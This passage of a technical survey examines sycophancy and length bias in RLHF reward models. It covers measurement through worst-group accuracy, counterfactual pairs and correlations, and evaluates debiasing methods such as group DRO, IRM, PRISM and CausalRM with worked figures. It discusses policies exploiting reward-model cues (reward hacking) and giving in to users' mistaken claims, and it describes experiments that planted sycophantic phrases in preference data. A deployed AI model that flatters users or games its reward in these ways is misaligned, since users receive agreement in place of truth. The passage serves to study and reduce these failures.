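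Another of their experiments separates the reward model's contribution more cleanly. For each of the misconceptions described earlier, they drew 4,096 answers from a language model told to be sycophantic and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model therefore accounts for about 50 points of the sycophancy, and the policy accounts for the other 25 because it produced no truthful answer in those cases.

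Tests at successive stages of training show that some sycophancy predates preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, starting with base models trained only to predict text. They measured separately, as differences in log odds, how strongly a user's claim pushes the model towards a wrong answer and how large a lead the correct answer had before the claim. A push of 1.5 overturns a lead of 1, but a push of 3 doesn't overturn a lead of 5, so a model can be more affected by a user's claim and still change its answers less often.

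Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training largely kept this ranking of sources but made the models' margins in favor of their preferred answers two to twenty times as large. Larger margins make answers harder to change, so counting only changed answers can make preference training seem to remove this deference.

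Giving in during a conversation followed a different pattern. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version gave in more often than its base model. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced this. OLMo 2 gave in more often after each stage.

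In the Tülu 3 result, the habit was present before the preference stage began, so that stage can't be its only source. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly if the answers used for fine-tuning came from models already trained on those preferences. The measurements are limited mostly to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they record only the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question. Yao and colleagues cite other work in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in about half the time, so the result may depend on the models or on how researchers set up a conversation with a base model.

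Whether auditing a reward model can reveal sycophancy also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues increased sycophancy using DPO, which has no separate reward model to audit.

A known bias in a reward model may also fail to appear in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that had strongly favoured direct answers over hedged ones in the audit by Fein and colleagues. After 600 steps at β = 0.02, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy had not changed. They changed only in runs with a length penalty, so a correction for one cue can also affect others. The stock hedge used in the audit may be too rare in ordinary text for the policy to raise its reward much by avoiding it.

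## Can worst-group accuracy diagnose a reward model?

Worst-group accuracy can reveal that a reward model does badly on pairs where people chose the shorter, less confident or less agreeable answer, a failure that average accuracy can hide. It cannot show by itself that a cue such as length caused the failure. The measure comes from image and text classification, where most labels are facts and an example either has a cue or lacks it. Preference labels are judgments, and cues such as length vary by degree, so a low score needs to be checked with other tests.

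### The waterbirds example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label without being part of the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the number of training images in each group:

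| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues define a group as one combination of label and spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. After standard training, their network classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender the spurious attribute, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

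The problem appears only on unseen examples, since the same network got every training image right, including the 56 waterbirds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same pattern in other image classifiers, which often reached perfect training accuracy on small groups but in several cases fell below 10% on new images.

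### From birds to preference pairs

Length divides preference pairs into two groups: pairs in which people chose the longer answer, and cue-conflicting pairs, in which they chose the shorter one. Labeling the answers A and B would give four combinations of which is chosen and which is longer, but the labels are arbitrary and a reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping them changes nothing. Confidence and agreement with the user divide the data in the same way.

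Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs and people chose the longer answer in 700 of them.

| Reward model | Longer answer chosen (700) | Shorter answer chosen (300) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores length only | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Uneven | 90% | 45% | 76.5% |
| Even | 77% | 75% | 76.4% |

The uneven and even models would rank next to each other on a public leaderboard, although the uneven one is less accurate than chance on comparisons where people chose the shorter answer.

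Few papers report reward-model accuracy split this way. The clearest figures come from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested them on about 5,000 others. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. They also trained versions with a correction for length.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
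|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Average accuracy barely reflected the correction's effect. It changed by less than 1 point, while accuracy on cue-conflicting pairs rose by 9 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma.

The cue-conflicting pairs are not always the worst group. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) distinguishes worst-group accuracy, measured on whichever group the model does worst on, from minority-group accuracy, measured on the smallest group in the data. The two can differ for newer reward models that penalise padding, because these models may do worst on pairs in which people chose the longer answer. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose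 the shorter one shows which length a model favours.

A low score can also mean either that the reward model cannot judge quality, or that it judges quality well but gives the cue more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found the second case in Waterbirds. Their network scored 73.8% on its worst group but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds.

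Every answer has some length, so one way to control for length is to test a reward model on answers of about equal length. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, the AllenAI model usually picked the correct solution when it was about as long as the wrong one, so its lower accuracy on padded solutions shows the length cue outweighing an ability to recognise correct solutions. DeBERTa did no better than chance at similar lengths, so it had little of that ability even without a length difference.

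### Where to draw the line between groups

The background in a Waterbirds image is either land or water, but the length difference between the two answers in a preference pair can be any number of words. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. Splitting pairs at a difference of zero puts a pair that differs by one word in the same group as a pair that differs by 300.

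The cut-off for counting a pair as cue-conflicting can change the result. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, and the chosen answer always scores 0.3 points higher on quality. The model then ranks a pair wrongly whenever the chosen answer is more than 60 words shorter. If four-fifths of the cue-conflicting pairs differ by less than that, its accuracy on the group is 80%. If the tester counts only pairs that differ by more than 60 words, its accuracy is 0%. Reporting accuracy at several sizes of difference avoids having to choose a single cut-off.

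Equal differences in length may not have equal effects on reward either. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward against length and found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A 50-token difference might therefore decide a comparison between answers of 40 and 90 tokens but not one between answers of 400 and 450. Their curve pools answers to different prompts, though, so some of its shape may reflect what the prompts called for.

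Confidence and agreement can't be measured by a simple count, as length can, so a person or a language model has to sort the pairs, and sorting mistakes make a biased model look better. The uneven model above is 45% accurate on the cue-conflicting group and 90% accurate on the other. If 10% of the pairs in each group are misplaced in the other, the group labeled cue-conflicting contains 270 pairs that belong there and 70 that don't, and the model's accuracy on it appears to be 54% instead of 45%.

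### When the cue is partly informative

A water background never makes a bird a waterbird, so a classifier should give it no weight. But length can be relevant to a reward model, because on some prompts the longer answer is usually better.

Worst-group accuracy can rank a reward model that guesses above one that uses length correctly. In the earlier example, the longer answer is better on 80% of hard prompts, and length has no bearing on easy ones. Suppose there are 500 pairs of each kind and raters always choose the better answer. One model cannot judge content but uses length correctly, picking the longer answer on hard prompts and guessing on easy ones. It is right on 81% of the pairs in which raters chose the longer answer and 36% of the others, or 65% of all pairs. A second model guesses on every pair and scores 50% in both groups.

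Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two ways of reducing the correlation between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured longer answers, the failure rate more than doubled. A tester who checked only pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter could miss that damage.

The remedy is to divide the pairs by prompt as well, and check separately whether the reward model overrates longer answers when the extra length adds no information and underrates them when it does. Someone then has to decide which prompts need a detailed answer without looking at which answers the raters chose, since otherwise the groups would just repeat the raters' preferences.

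### When labels are opinions

Wrong labels can distort worst-group accuracy even in bird classification. On the Waterbirds dataset, two methods did better on a supposedly harder version of the test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) traces this odd result to three species of landbird labelled as waterbirds.

Preference data contain many more such cases. If raters picked the worse answer in 100 of the 300 cue-conflicting pairs above, a perfect judge of quality would agree with them only on the other 200 and score 67%.

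Rater mistakes can be more common among cue-conflicting pairs, where raters chose the shorter answer, even if raters ignore length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 750 of 1,000 pairs and raters choose wrongly 20% of the time, regardless of length. They choose the shorter answer correctly in 200 pairs and by mistake in 150. A judge that always picks the better answer would then agree with the raters on 57% of the cue-conflicting pairs and 92% of the rest, a gap of 35 points with no reliance on length.

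The gap that Zhao and colleagues found therefore needs a baseline: how well would a reward model that ignores length do on the same pairs? Assume that its mistakes and the raters' are unrelated to length and to each other. Then

accuracy on cue-conflicting pairs = ½ + C(1 − S/R) / (2(1 − S)).

C, S and R are each calculated by doubling a proportion and then subtracting 1. The proportion is the model's overall accuracy for C, the share of pairs in which people chose the longer answer for S, and the rate at which two raters agree for R. If raters always agree, R is 1 and the formula gives the model's overall accuracy. The table uses S = 0.16, from the 58% share, and two rates of agreement. One is the 72.6% rate among the InstructGPT contractors, who labelled different data, and the other is a more pessimistic guess.

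| Standard reward model | Measured | Ignoring length, raters agree 72.6% | Ignoring length, raters agree 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.6% | 62.6% | 57.5% |

Gemma's result is too low for either baseline to explain, which is good evidence that length, or something correlated with it, influences its scores. The interpretation of Qwen's result depends on how noisy the labels are. If raters agree only 63% of the time, most of Qwen's apparent bias would occur even if it didn't rely on length.

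Even Gemma's result does not show whether the fault came from the raters or the reward model. The same pool of raters labelled the training and test pairs, so if they like length for its own sake, a reward model that accurately learns their preferences will also do worse on cue-conflicting pairs. In an extreme case, the two answers in every pair are equally good and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that gives the longer answer the correct 0.4-point advantage will always rank it first, and so will score 0% on the pairs where raters chose the shorter one.

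Raters can also make most of their mistakes on pairs where the label agrees with the cue. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between clinical answers with ratings of their safety. Preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities most critical for safety. A reward model that scored the safer answer higher would often disagree with such labels, and more of its apparent errors might come from pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer.

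### Many cues, and cues nobody listed

The number of groups doubles with each cue, so K cues make 2^K groups, even without counting pairs in which the answers are equal on a cue. Length, confidence and agreement make eight groups, and the 23 features that Sharma and colleagues measured would make more than 8 million.

The lowest score stops being informative well before that point. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 75% in every group, and each group has 50 test pairs. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 66% with eight groups and about 62% with 32.

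Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, show how unstable worst-group accuracy can be. They predicted star ratings from product reviews and treated each reviewer as a group. In two sets of more than 1,000 new reviewers, a standard classifier's worst-group accuracy was 6.3% and 12.0%. The tenth percentile, the accuracy that nine-tenths of reviewers exceed, was much steadier at 54.7% and 53.3%. Liu and colleagues propose combining the losses of several poorly performing groups, with a weight of 1 for the worst group, 0.63 for the next, 0.5 for the third and so on.

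Splitting the data by one cue at a time keeps the groups large, but cues overlap. Lamparth and colleagues identify sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to occur with length. Low accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter might therefore come from a preference for confidence rather than for length.

A larger difficulty is that someone has to name a cue before examples can be grouped by it. A reward model can be equally accurate across the groups for every named cue and still depend on one that nobody named. Fein and colleagues say that no one had previously studied how answer order affects reward models, so no earlier test would have grouped examples by it.

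Withholding part of a reward model's input can reveal that such a cue exists. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models for questions about images. Some trained on the text alone still predicted preferences unreasonably well, which suggests they relied on shortcuts in the wording. One could similarly train a text reward model on answers without their prompts. High accuracy would be a warning but not proof of a fault, since some answers are clearly poor whatever the question.

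*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* uses differences between raters instead. In theory, this approach can recover the features that every rater cares about without specifying the spurious ones, as long as no spurious feature influences every rater. A widely shared preference for longer responses would violate that condition.

Researchers can also plant a cue in the preference data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes adding a sycophantic opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the two draws are independent, only the chosen answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs and only the rejected one in 4%. This imbalance is close to the one in Waterbirds, and the groups are known exactly. Planting a cue tests whether a training method resists that cue, but it cannot show which cues an existing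 reward model has learned from ordinary data.

### Other ways to detect reliance on a cue

A **counterfactual pair** is two versions of one answer that differ mainly in the cue. These pairs address the two worst problems with groups, because the test needs no label for which answer is better and other cues stay roughly constant. Bharadwaj and colleagues use them because a plain correlation can mix up the effects of several features. The test compares the reward model's preferences with people's preferences on the same pairs, not with an even split. It covers only cues that someone has named, and rewriting an answer to change the cue can also change its content.

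Counting how often the version with more of the cue wins also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A reward model that added 0.01 points to every longer version would pick it every time, but such a small bonus would rarely decide between two substantially different answers. The average score difference is more informative, but it has to be compared with the model's typical gap between chosen and rejected answers. On RewardBench 2, according to Fein and colleagues, that gap averages 2.81 points for the AllenAI model and 10.68 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A bonus of 1 point is over a third of the gap for the first model and less than a tenth for the second.

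**Correlation between score and cue** is cheap to measure because it needs neither labels nor rewriting. The result depends heavily on whether one pools the answers to all prompts or compares only answers to the same prompt. Covariance, the unscaled form of correlation, splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average scores.

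The second part does not affect which answer to a prompt wins. Suppose answers about boiling points average 20 words and a reward of 1 point, answers about insurance disputes average 400 words and 3 points, and length makes no difference within either set. The pooled correlation between length and reward is strongly positive, although the reward model does not favour longer answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 2 points from every insurance answer would remove the correlation without changing which answer to any prompt wins.

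Fein and colleagues show that the pooled figure can mislead. They applied Huang and colleagues' length correction to their five reward models and repeated the AlpacaEval test described earlier. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which suggests that the correction worked. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the corrected model favoured shorter answers in the comparisons that best-of-N makes.

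*PIKA* (2025) reports both kinds of evidence for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The pooled correlation between length and reward was 0.31, but the reward model scored the longest answer highest on only 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right. However, if length and reward were unrelated, the longest answer would win on 20% of prompts, so it still won about 1.5 times as often as expected.

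A within-prompt correlation between length and reward does not hold quality fixed, so it can be positive because the longer answers are better. Averaging over prompts can also hide opposite errors. A correlation of +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half averages to zero, but for a partially informative cue, both signs could be wrong.

**Style-controlled accuracy** tests whether a reward model still prefers a correct answer when the wrong one has the more attractive style. The maths test by Fein and colleagues works this way, except that the newer models penalised the padding. The method shows whether the cue outweighs quality, which neither a correlation nor a counterfactual pair can show, and it can use correctness in place of raters' opinions. *RM-Bench* (2024) evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best did little or no better than chance when style worked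 against the correct answer. Its results also correlated strongly with policy performance. Those models predate the four newer ones in the 2026 audit. The approach also works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, which excludes much of what people ask of a chat model.

Both style-controlled and worst-group accuracy record only which answer scored higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that ranking accuracy is the main measure of reward models because it needs only preference labels. The paper argues that this measure is too coarse, since different reward errors affect training in different ways. A pair the reward model gets wrong by 0.01 points counts the same as one it gets wrong by 5. At β = 1, the first error would make the optimal policy's ratio of worse to better answers 1% higher than the reference policy's, and the second would make it about 150 times as high.

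## Do reweighting and invariance methods make reward models less biased?

Some reweighting and invariance methods make a reward model rely less on a spurious cue, but the clearest results come from experiments in which researchers added the cue to the data. Reweighting preference pairs by length can reduce a preference for long answers, but it can also make the model score long answers too low on prompts that need them. No published experiment appears to have tested the four best-known methods from classification on human preference pairs grouped by a naturally occurring cue.

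### Four methods from classification

**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. For a reward model r, the loss of a group g of preference pairs is

L_g(r) = average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs in g.

The reward model r is trained to minimize the largest of its group losses L_g. If the cue is length, one group contains the pairs in which people chose the longer answer, and the other contains the pairs in which they chose the shorter one.

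The algorithm gives each group a weight and alternates between two steps. It first multiplies each weight by exp(η · L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the reward model to lower the weighted sum of the losses. A group with a high loss counts for more until its loss comes down.

A large network can memorise a small group, so a low training loss does not guarantee good results on new examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early and used strong weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small.

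**Just Train Twice** does not require group labels, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. It trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. A reward model gets a preference pair wrong when it scores the rejected answer higher. The uneven reward model in the earlier example made 70 errors among the 700 pairs in which people chose the longer answer and 165 among the other 300. Those 300 pairs, which conflict with the length cue, make up 30% of the data but account for 70% of the errors.

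Rater mistakes make it riskier to upweight a first model's errors in preference data than in photographs of birds. Suppose raters pick the worse answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs. A first model that always scored the better answer higher would disagree with the labels on exactly those 200 pairs. Counting each one four times would give the wrong labels as much weight as the 800 right ones.

**Last-layer retraining** is the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that a network misled by the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and refits only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. A reward model's score is w · h(x, y), where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and w contains the last layer's weights. Retraining adjusts w alone to minimise the average of

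−log σ(w · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected))).

This takes little compute, but it can help only if h already contains information about quality. The AllenAI model would be a good candidate and DeBERTa a poor one, judging by the maths results in the audit by Fein and colleagues.

**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) uses data from several sources, called environments, and looks for one predictor that is optimal in all of them. The exact version is too hard to compute, so researchers usually add a penalty to the loss. For preference pairs, it becomes

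sum over environments e of L_e(r) + λ · G_e²,

where G_e is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if one stretched all its score gaps by a common factor. G_e is zero when neither stretching nor shrinking the gaps slightly would improve the fit.

Suppose length is the only feature, and the longer answer wins 70% of pairs in one environment and 90% in another of the same size. Ordinary training gives the longer answer a reward lead of 1.39 points, which corresponds to the average win rate of 80%. A lead of 0.85 would fit the first environment better and 2.20 would fit the second better, so IRM penalizes the lead of 1.39 in both. A lead of zero incurs no penalty, because rescaling zero leaves it at zero. A large penalty weight λ therefore pushes the reward for length towards zero. If the longer answer instead won 70% of pairs in both environments, a lead of 0.85 would fit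 both, and IRM would keep it.

This dependence on environments explains many of IRM's failures. If the environments are groups of raters who all like long answers, the bias is stable across them and IRM doesn't remove it. When the environments are different subjects, length may be a better sign of quality in some than in others, so IRM may discard useful information.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on three text classification datasets, creating a shortcut in each dataset in three different ways. The shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test data. IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than standard training in all nine cases, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network, so the results may not carry over to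 a fully fine-tuned reward model.

Earlier studies found no consistent advantage for invariant risk minimization (IRM) on natural shifts in the data. In natural language inference, where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the training environments were ordinary text genres. It helped more when researchers built the environments to contain different amounts of a known bias.

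### Is balancing harmless?

Last-layer retraining gives equal weight to pairs in which people chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. Developers can also balance the whole training set this way. Because Bradley-Terry training is a form of logistic regression, giving k times as much weight to the pairs in which people chose the shorter answer has a predictable effect on a sufficiently flexible model. On every pair, the learned odds for the longer answer are divided by k, so its lead in score falls by log k.

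In the earlier example of hard and easy prompts, raters choose the longer answer in 65% of all pairs. Balancing requires k = 65/35, or about 1.86, which reduces the longer answer's lead by 0.62 points. Suppose the reward model can distinguish hard prompts from easy ones but can't evaluate the content of answers.

| Prompts | How often the longer answer is better | Probability learned normally | Probability learned after balancing |
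|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Easy | 50% | 50% | 35% |

The model was correct before balancing, but afterwards it undervalues length on hard prompts and penalises it on easy ones. Balancing can also reverse some rankings. If the data included a few prompts of a third kind, on which the longer answer is better 60% of the time, balancing would lower the model's estimate to 45%, and the model would score the shorter answer higher.

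Group DRO would produce almost the same result. The loss for pairs in which people chose the shorter answer would fall from 0.95 to 0.64, while the loss for the other pairs would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. This would achieve group DRO's objective of reducing the highest group loss.

Balancing works as intended in the opposite case, where the two answers in every pair are equally good. If raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, balancing removes exactly the 0.4 points that come from their preference for length. Real data probably mix the two cases, and the number of pairs in each group is not enough to determine the proportions.

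Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that balancing the data by length lowered the correlation between length and reward but made reward models less accurate. On Stack, accuracy remained above chance, which they took as evidence that reward models can learn features independent of length.

A debiasing method can lower a reward model's accuracy without making the model worse. If the test labels favour length, a reward model that stops favouring it will disagree with more of those labels. In the Stack experiment described earlier, simulated annotators preferred the policy trained after balancing.

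Failures on prompts that need long answers are more worrying. *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth and colleagues cites *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) as evidence that weakening the link between length and reward can more than double the failure rate where annotators favoured longer answers. The calculation above predicts the same pattern for balancing. Some of those annotators may have been rewarding padding, so some of the additional failures may not be worse judgements. Even so, balancing by length is not a safe default. Balancing only the prompts on which extra length is padding would be safer, but someone would first have to identify them.

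### Groups of people and groups defined by cues

Researchers have applied group DRO to preferences, but mainly to protect groups of people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that training on pooled choices favours the majority's preferences. Its method uses DPO and minimises the loss of whichever group the policy fits worst. It also adjusts for group size so that, as *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) explains, it does not disadvantage small groups.

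On survey data about opinions from around the world, this improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the differences in loss between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they describe a compromise between the two aims.

A worst-group objective can preserve a bias because it treats each group's choices as correct, while correcting for a spurious feature means no longer following some of those choices. If one group of people likes flattery more than the others and the policy fits that group worst, the method will make the policy more flattering for that group.

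The method also cannot be applied directly to cue-defined groups because it adds the user's group to the prompt. A developer may know a user's country or profession when the model is in use, but a group such as "people chose the shorter answer" is known only after the choice. If the prompt included that group during training, the reward model could identify the chosen answer by comparing lengths. Leaving the group out of the prompt and keeping only the worst-group loss gives the group DRO objective above.

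Ramesh and colleagues say that their groups could also be topics, such as maths and physics. Grouping by topic would protect a topic on which the policy does badly, but it would help with length bias only if the prompts in some topic happened to conflict with the length cue.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, used an algorithm to sort examples into six clusters based on the network's representations of the prompts and answers, rather than grouping them by person or cue. They then changed how common each cluster was in the test data. Their method combines worst-group weighting with small disturbances to the prompts and a term that allows for wrong labels.

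Worst-group weighting alone barely changed accuracy on the worst cluster. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, that accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary DPO and 76.8% with group weighting. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 83.4% with both. The full method reached 81.7% on the Qwen model, but perturbing the prompts without group weighting gave 80.4%.

This is weak evidence that group DRO fails to reduce reliance on spurious cues. Under ordinary DPO, the Qwen model's worst cluster was less than 6 points below its average, compared with 37 points in Waterbirds, so there was little imbalance to correct. The clusters also may not separate pairs that follow a cue from pairs that conflict with it.

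The term for wrong labels may be more useful for preference data. It adds ρ times the score gap to the loss whenever the chosen answer is ahead, where ρ is the largest share of labels that the method assumes could be wrong. The loss for a single pair is then lowest when the gap is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 at ρ = 0.05. In ordinary DPO, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The added term reduces overconfidence in any one choice, but it applies equally whether the gap comes from content or from a spurious cue.

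*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) explains that developers rarely use group methods to address cues because annotations of spurious attributes are often hard to obtain. This objection is weak for length, since a program can count words. Researchers could train a reward model with each of the four methods on a public preference dataset, and compare the results with ordinary training and simple balancing, without collecting new human labels.

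### Penalising a cue during training

Instead of grouping pairs, one can penalise the reward model when its scores depend on a cue. PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, does this for several cues at once. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K measures how similar the two answers' cues are, from close to 0 when they are very different to 1 when they are identical. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each cue across a batch of answers. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, while GPT-4o rates properties such as sycophancy from 0 to 10.

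Ye and colleagues call PRISM "group-invariant" in the mathematical sense, where a group is a set of transformations, such as making an answer longer or its tone more positive. PRISM does not divide the preference pairs into subsets.

The K term probably has only a small effect. It has the same value whether the longer answer was chosen or rejected, so it cannot single out cue-conflicting pairs. It only pushes the model toward a slightly larger score gap when the cues are similar. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, a pair with identical cues affects training at most about a tenth more strongly than a pair with very different cues and the same score gap. Most of PRISM's effect on the correlations therefore probably comes from R.

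R pools answers to different prompts, so it can mislead in the same way as the pooled correlations discussed earlier. GPT-4o's ratings also include helpfulness. If R covers that rating, it pushes the reward model away from a quality the model should reward.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a causal reward model to keep the whole distribution of scores similar at every level of a specified cue. For length, the method sorts answers into bins from short to long and penalises differences between the bins' score distributions. An "unconditional" version compares all answers, while a "conditional" version compares chosen and rejected answers separately, each within its own group.

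The choice between the unconditional and conditional versions matters when the cue and quality are correlated. Suppose 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good, and a perfect reward model gives good answers 1 point and bad ones 0. Long answers then average 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so the unconditional version penalises the perfect model. The conditional version would not penalise it if people chose all the good answers and rejected all the bad ones, because chosen answers of every length would score 1 and rejected ones 0.

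CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the network's representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward only from the causal part. Nobody has to name a cue in order to use it. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the network learns to make those predictions fail. A further loss term ensures that the two parts together can reconstruct the original representation.

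Training cannot guarantee that the causal and non-causal parts match their names, because the network cannot learn from choices alone which predictors are legitimate. If length predicts people's choices, the second predictor can use it, so training pushes the network to remove length from the non-causal part. The ordinary preference loss also pushes the network to put length in the causal part. The only opposing pressure is a penalty on how much information the causal part carries, which should remove weak predictors first.

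### Results with planted cues

The largest improvements come from tests in which researchers planted a phrase. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer, then added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and to the start of the rejected one otherwise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts. That figure fell to 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

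This measure can make a small change look large. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, the fall from 92.7% to 19.8% would mean that it appeared in 96.8% of answers instead of 99.8%. The true reduction may be much bigger, since the phrase could have disappeared entirely from the answers to some prompts. The published percentages are consistent with either case. The user's suggestion in these prompts was also always correct, so the experiment tested whether training could discourage a stock phrase, not whether it could stop a policy from agreeing with mistaken users.

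The phrase planted in CausalRM's test was "Sure, here is the response:", which has even less to do with sycophancy. It appeared mostly in chosen responses during training, but in 30% of both chosen and rejected responses in the test. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% when trained and tested on clean HH-RLHF data to 59.2% with the planted phrase, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

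The standard model's drop in accuracy is about what we would expect if it chose by the phrase alone whenever only one response contained it. If the phrase occurs independently in each response, this happens in 42% of test pairs. Getting half of those right and doing as well as before on the rest would give an accuracy of 62%. CausalRM clearly avoided most of this drop.

Wang and colleagues also created correlations by filtering real text, such as by keeping positive restaurant reviews only if they mentioned food. The conditional version greatly reduced the bias on the restaurant data and raised accuracy to at least 97%. On film reviews it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%. A classifier that often guesses will also show little bias, so part of that reduction may have no value. The unconditional version reached 88% accuracy on the film reviews but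 left more of the bias, and neither version was better on every dataset.

A planted phrase gives researchers full control over the cue but makes the problem easier. The phrase is a fixed string that carries no useful information on any prompt, so a method can remove its influence entirely without doing harm. Length and confidence vary by degree, overlap with content and are sometimes signs of quality. Success with a planted phrase therefore does not show that a method can reduce an unwanted preference for length while keeping the preference where length reflects quality.

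### Results with natural cues

Wang and colleagues found that, on ordinary preference data, stronger penalties made reward models rank shorter answers higher. Policies trained with either version of the penalty generally won more comparisons than policies trained with a standard reward model and a simple length penalty. The penalty can therefore control length, but these results don't show how strong it should be, since a reward model that ranks short answers first may have overcorrected.

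They also applied the method to 35,567 HH-RLHF examples that mention demographic characteristics. A measure of how much race, gender and age influenced a policy's decisions in implicit cases fell from 0.224 with a standard reward model to 0.107 with the unconditional version. The penalty had little effect on the policy's win rate on general questions. A person's race and gender should rarely affect such decisions, so removing their influence is less risky than removing the influence of length.

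Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, while the best alternative method scored 87.0%. A standard reward model based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 84.7% across the benchmark's four categories. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy. If these correlations were calculated by pooling answers to different prompts, as the penalty is, PRISM's scores may still correlate with these features among answers to the same prompt.

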